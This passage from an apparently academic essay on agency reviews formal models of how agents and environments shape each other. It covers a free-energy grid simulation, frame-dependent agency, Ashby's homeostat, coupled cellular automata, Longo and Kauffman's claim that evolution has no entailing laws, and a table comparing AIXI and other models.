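*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) goes further by simulating an agent and an environment that change by nearly the same rule. The agent follows the free-energy principle, according to which living things act to avoid surprising observations. The surprise of an observation with probability p is −ln p, which is 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. The agent can calculate free energy, which is an upper limit on this surprise. Its goals are expectations that it will reach its target and will not stand on closed squares.

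The agent moves on an 8-by-8 grid and has 16 moves per trial to get from the bottom left corner to the top left. The direct route is closed, but a longer one is open. The agent knows its position, sees only whether its current square is open or closed, and plans one move ahead.

For each square, the agent keeps one count of open observations and one of closed observations, and adds 1 to the matching count at each visit. The environment has its own pair of counts, which determine how likely the square is to be open. Each visit adds 1 to the environment's open count, much as people who cut across a lawn wear a path into it.

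The starting counts determine how easily the agent and the environment change. If an agent starts with 1/8 in both counts and sees a square closed once, it gives the square a 90% chance of being closed. If it had started with 2 in both, it would give only a 60% chance. A square with a closed count of 1 and an open count of 0 has an even chance of being open after one visit, but with a closed count of 16, the chance is only 1 in 17.

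After four trials, the combinations had led to different results:

| | Environment that changes slowly | Environment that changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that learns quickly | Finds the open route and keeps to it | Keeps to the open route and never discovers the shortcut it has opened |
| Agent that learns slowly | Does not find an open route | Wears a shortcut by repeating the same path |

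The quick learner in the changeable environment found the direct squares closed and did not try them again. The slow learner kept trying them until they opened, without learning that it had caused them to open.

Over 32 trials, the quick learner in the slow-changing environment had the lowest free energy. In the changeable environment, the same agent did much worse at first and continued to expect mild surprises, because it kept altering what it was trying to predict. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that fit is a property of the agent and environment as a pair. They also plot both sets of counts in a shared space, where the agent and the environment end up at the same point. This doesn't show that the two converged, because they measured each side's position relative to where it finished.

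Bruineberg and colleagues note that the environment in their model only reacts to the agent, without forming expectations about it or trying to lure it anywhere. *Extended active inference* goes further by treating the environment as having its own model of the creatures in it, which changes to make their actions less surprising.

The simulated environment responds to a tally of the agent's past actions, like the counting opponent in matching pennies, so AIXI could learn to predict it. The simulated agent could not, because Bruineberg and colleagues deliberately gave it no hypothesis that its own visits change the squares. They also kept its preferences and boundary fixed.

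### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

The symmetry that Abel and colleagues found between agents and environments also assumes that someone has already decided which signals pass between the two. In a separate paper, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such decisions are unavoidable. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each condition, they argue, depends on a choice that the system itself does not settle:

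- A person using a stick to feel the way could count as one system with the stick or as a system that ends at the hand.
- Whether a system is the source of an action can depend on which variables a causal model includes.
- A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could count as having the goal of 20 degrees. Any behaviour at all is optimal for a reward that is always zero.
- A policy that gives one fixed action for each input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting. It is not adaptive if only a change in the policy counts.

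Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame. Under the last condition, AIXI is adaptive in a frame based on its actions but not in one based on its policy.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues have not yet defined a reference frame mathematically. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but some frames are surely more useful than others. They mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps explain what it does. They leave open how to choose among frames.

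Frame-dependence only partly supports Weinbaum and Veitas. It fits their view that nature does not supply a ready-made line between agent and environment. But they also claim that a newly formed individual has an identity that "does not depend on an external observer", which Abel and colleagues would deny. The cluster index supports Abel and colleagues on this point. It identifies A and B by calculation, but only after a modeller has chosen the three parts and decided how high an index must be to count as a boundary.

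### A fixed law one level up

In both Lewontin's equations and the grid simulation, the two sides change each other by fixed rules. This suggests a general reply to Weinbaum and Veitas. A modeller who lets a rule change needs another rule for how it changes, and the two rules together form one fixed law for the whole system.

The psychiatrist and cyberneticist Ross Ashby gave the classic form of this argument. His example in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (Ashby, 1962) is the homeostat, a machine that keeps a few variables within safe limits. When a variable leaves its limits, a higher level of the machine keeps rewiring the lower level at random until the machine is stable. The lower level's rule changes, but the machine as a whole follows the same rule throughout. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes Ashby's conclusion that a machine can only appear to organise itself,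 and appears to when it is coupled to a second machine as part of a larger whole.

The argument also applies to the formation of boundaries. Weinbaum and Veitas suppose that parts which have interacted become more likely to interact again. For example, B might interact with either A or C at each step, with odds of (1 + past interactions with A) to (1 + past interactions with C). The odds are even at first and 2 to 1 in favor of A after one interaction with A. The share of B's interactions that involve A eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so in about a fifth of runs B eventually has more than 90% of its interactions with one partner.

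Nobody can know beforehand whether B will form a close pair or with whom, though one short rule gives the probability of every possible history. The interactions create the boundary, and no difference between A and C explains the result.

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) shows how far one part of a system can depart from any fixed rule of its own. The study used rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change step by step. A row of five cells has 2⁵ = 32 possible states, so under a fixed deterministic rule it must repeat a state within 32 steps. Adams and colleagues coupled one row, the "organism", to another, the "environment", and let the organism's rule change with the states of both. The organism could then run for longer without repeating itself and follow sequences that no single fixed rule they considered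 would produce. This worked better than letting the environment alone determine how the organism's rule changed.

The organism and its environment together still form a finite system. With five cells in each row and 256 possible rules for the organism, the system has at most 32 × 32 × 256 = 262,144 states. If it is deterministic, it must repeat a state within that many steps. The organism can look open-ended only because an observer leaves out the environment that drives it.

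### How could a defender reply?

One reply is that some systems have no joint law, because nobody could list the possibilities it would cover. In the example with A, B and C, the modeller named the parts and the two possible pairings in advance. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that evolution allows no such list. A physicist first states the relevant variables and then the law that connects them. In evolution, the relevant variables include the uses of an organism's parts, and a part can acquire uses that no procedure could have listed. They conclude that no one can write equations of motion for the living world. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) repeats the claim.

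This is the strongest answer to the regress, but it depends on how a model describes the world. A camera with a fixed number of pixels can produce only a fixed set of images, so a new species appears as a new arrangement of the same pixels. Laws over sequences of images do not need to refer to species or uses, and AIXI's hypotheses are laws of this kind.

Longo and colleagues also point out that most possible proteins of 200 amino acids will never exist, because there is not enough time to make them. That makes history important, but a prior can assign probability to things that never happen. Chance mutations are no obstacle either, because a probability law does not have to determine the outcome. Their argument therefore seems to show only that nobody can write the law in terms of functions and ways of life, which leaves open whether a law exists at another level of description. They would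 answer that a description without functions leaves out what natural selection acts on.

A defender can also accept the joint law but deny that it settles the matter, because a law for the whole system need not specify which part is the agent, where the agent's boundary lies or what its goal is. Nor need it give the whole system a goal, since Tanaka and colleagues show that there is usually no single function that organism and environment increase together. The table separates these questions.

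| Model | Law for the whole | Boundary | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI and its environment | Fixed | Given | Given, as a reward |
| Lewontin's corrected equations | Fixed | Given | Not represented |
| Grid simulation | Fixed | Given | Given, as expectations |
| Orseau and Ring's cellular automaton | Fixed | Given at first, but may dissolve | Given, as a scoring rule |
| A, B and C | Fixed | Can form | None |
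| Open-ended intelligence | Left open | Forms | Forms |

The regress is a good answer to the complaint that formal models use fixed laws, but not to the complaint that they start with a fixed division into agent, environment and goal, because a model can have a fixed law without that division. Even the embedded agents that hold beliefs about whole universes keep part of the division, since each universe in their mixture separates the agent's actions from its percepts.

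None of the models with a fixed law lets a goal form where there was none. To build a model that does, a modeller would need a test for when a goal has appeared, and Abel and colleagues' argument implies that any such test depends on a frame. One possible test, based on the simplicity prior, is to treat part of a system as an agent with a goal once this shortens the description of the system's history. The choice of reference machine would affect when the description becomes shorter, so it would be part of the frame.
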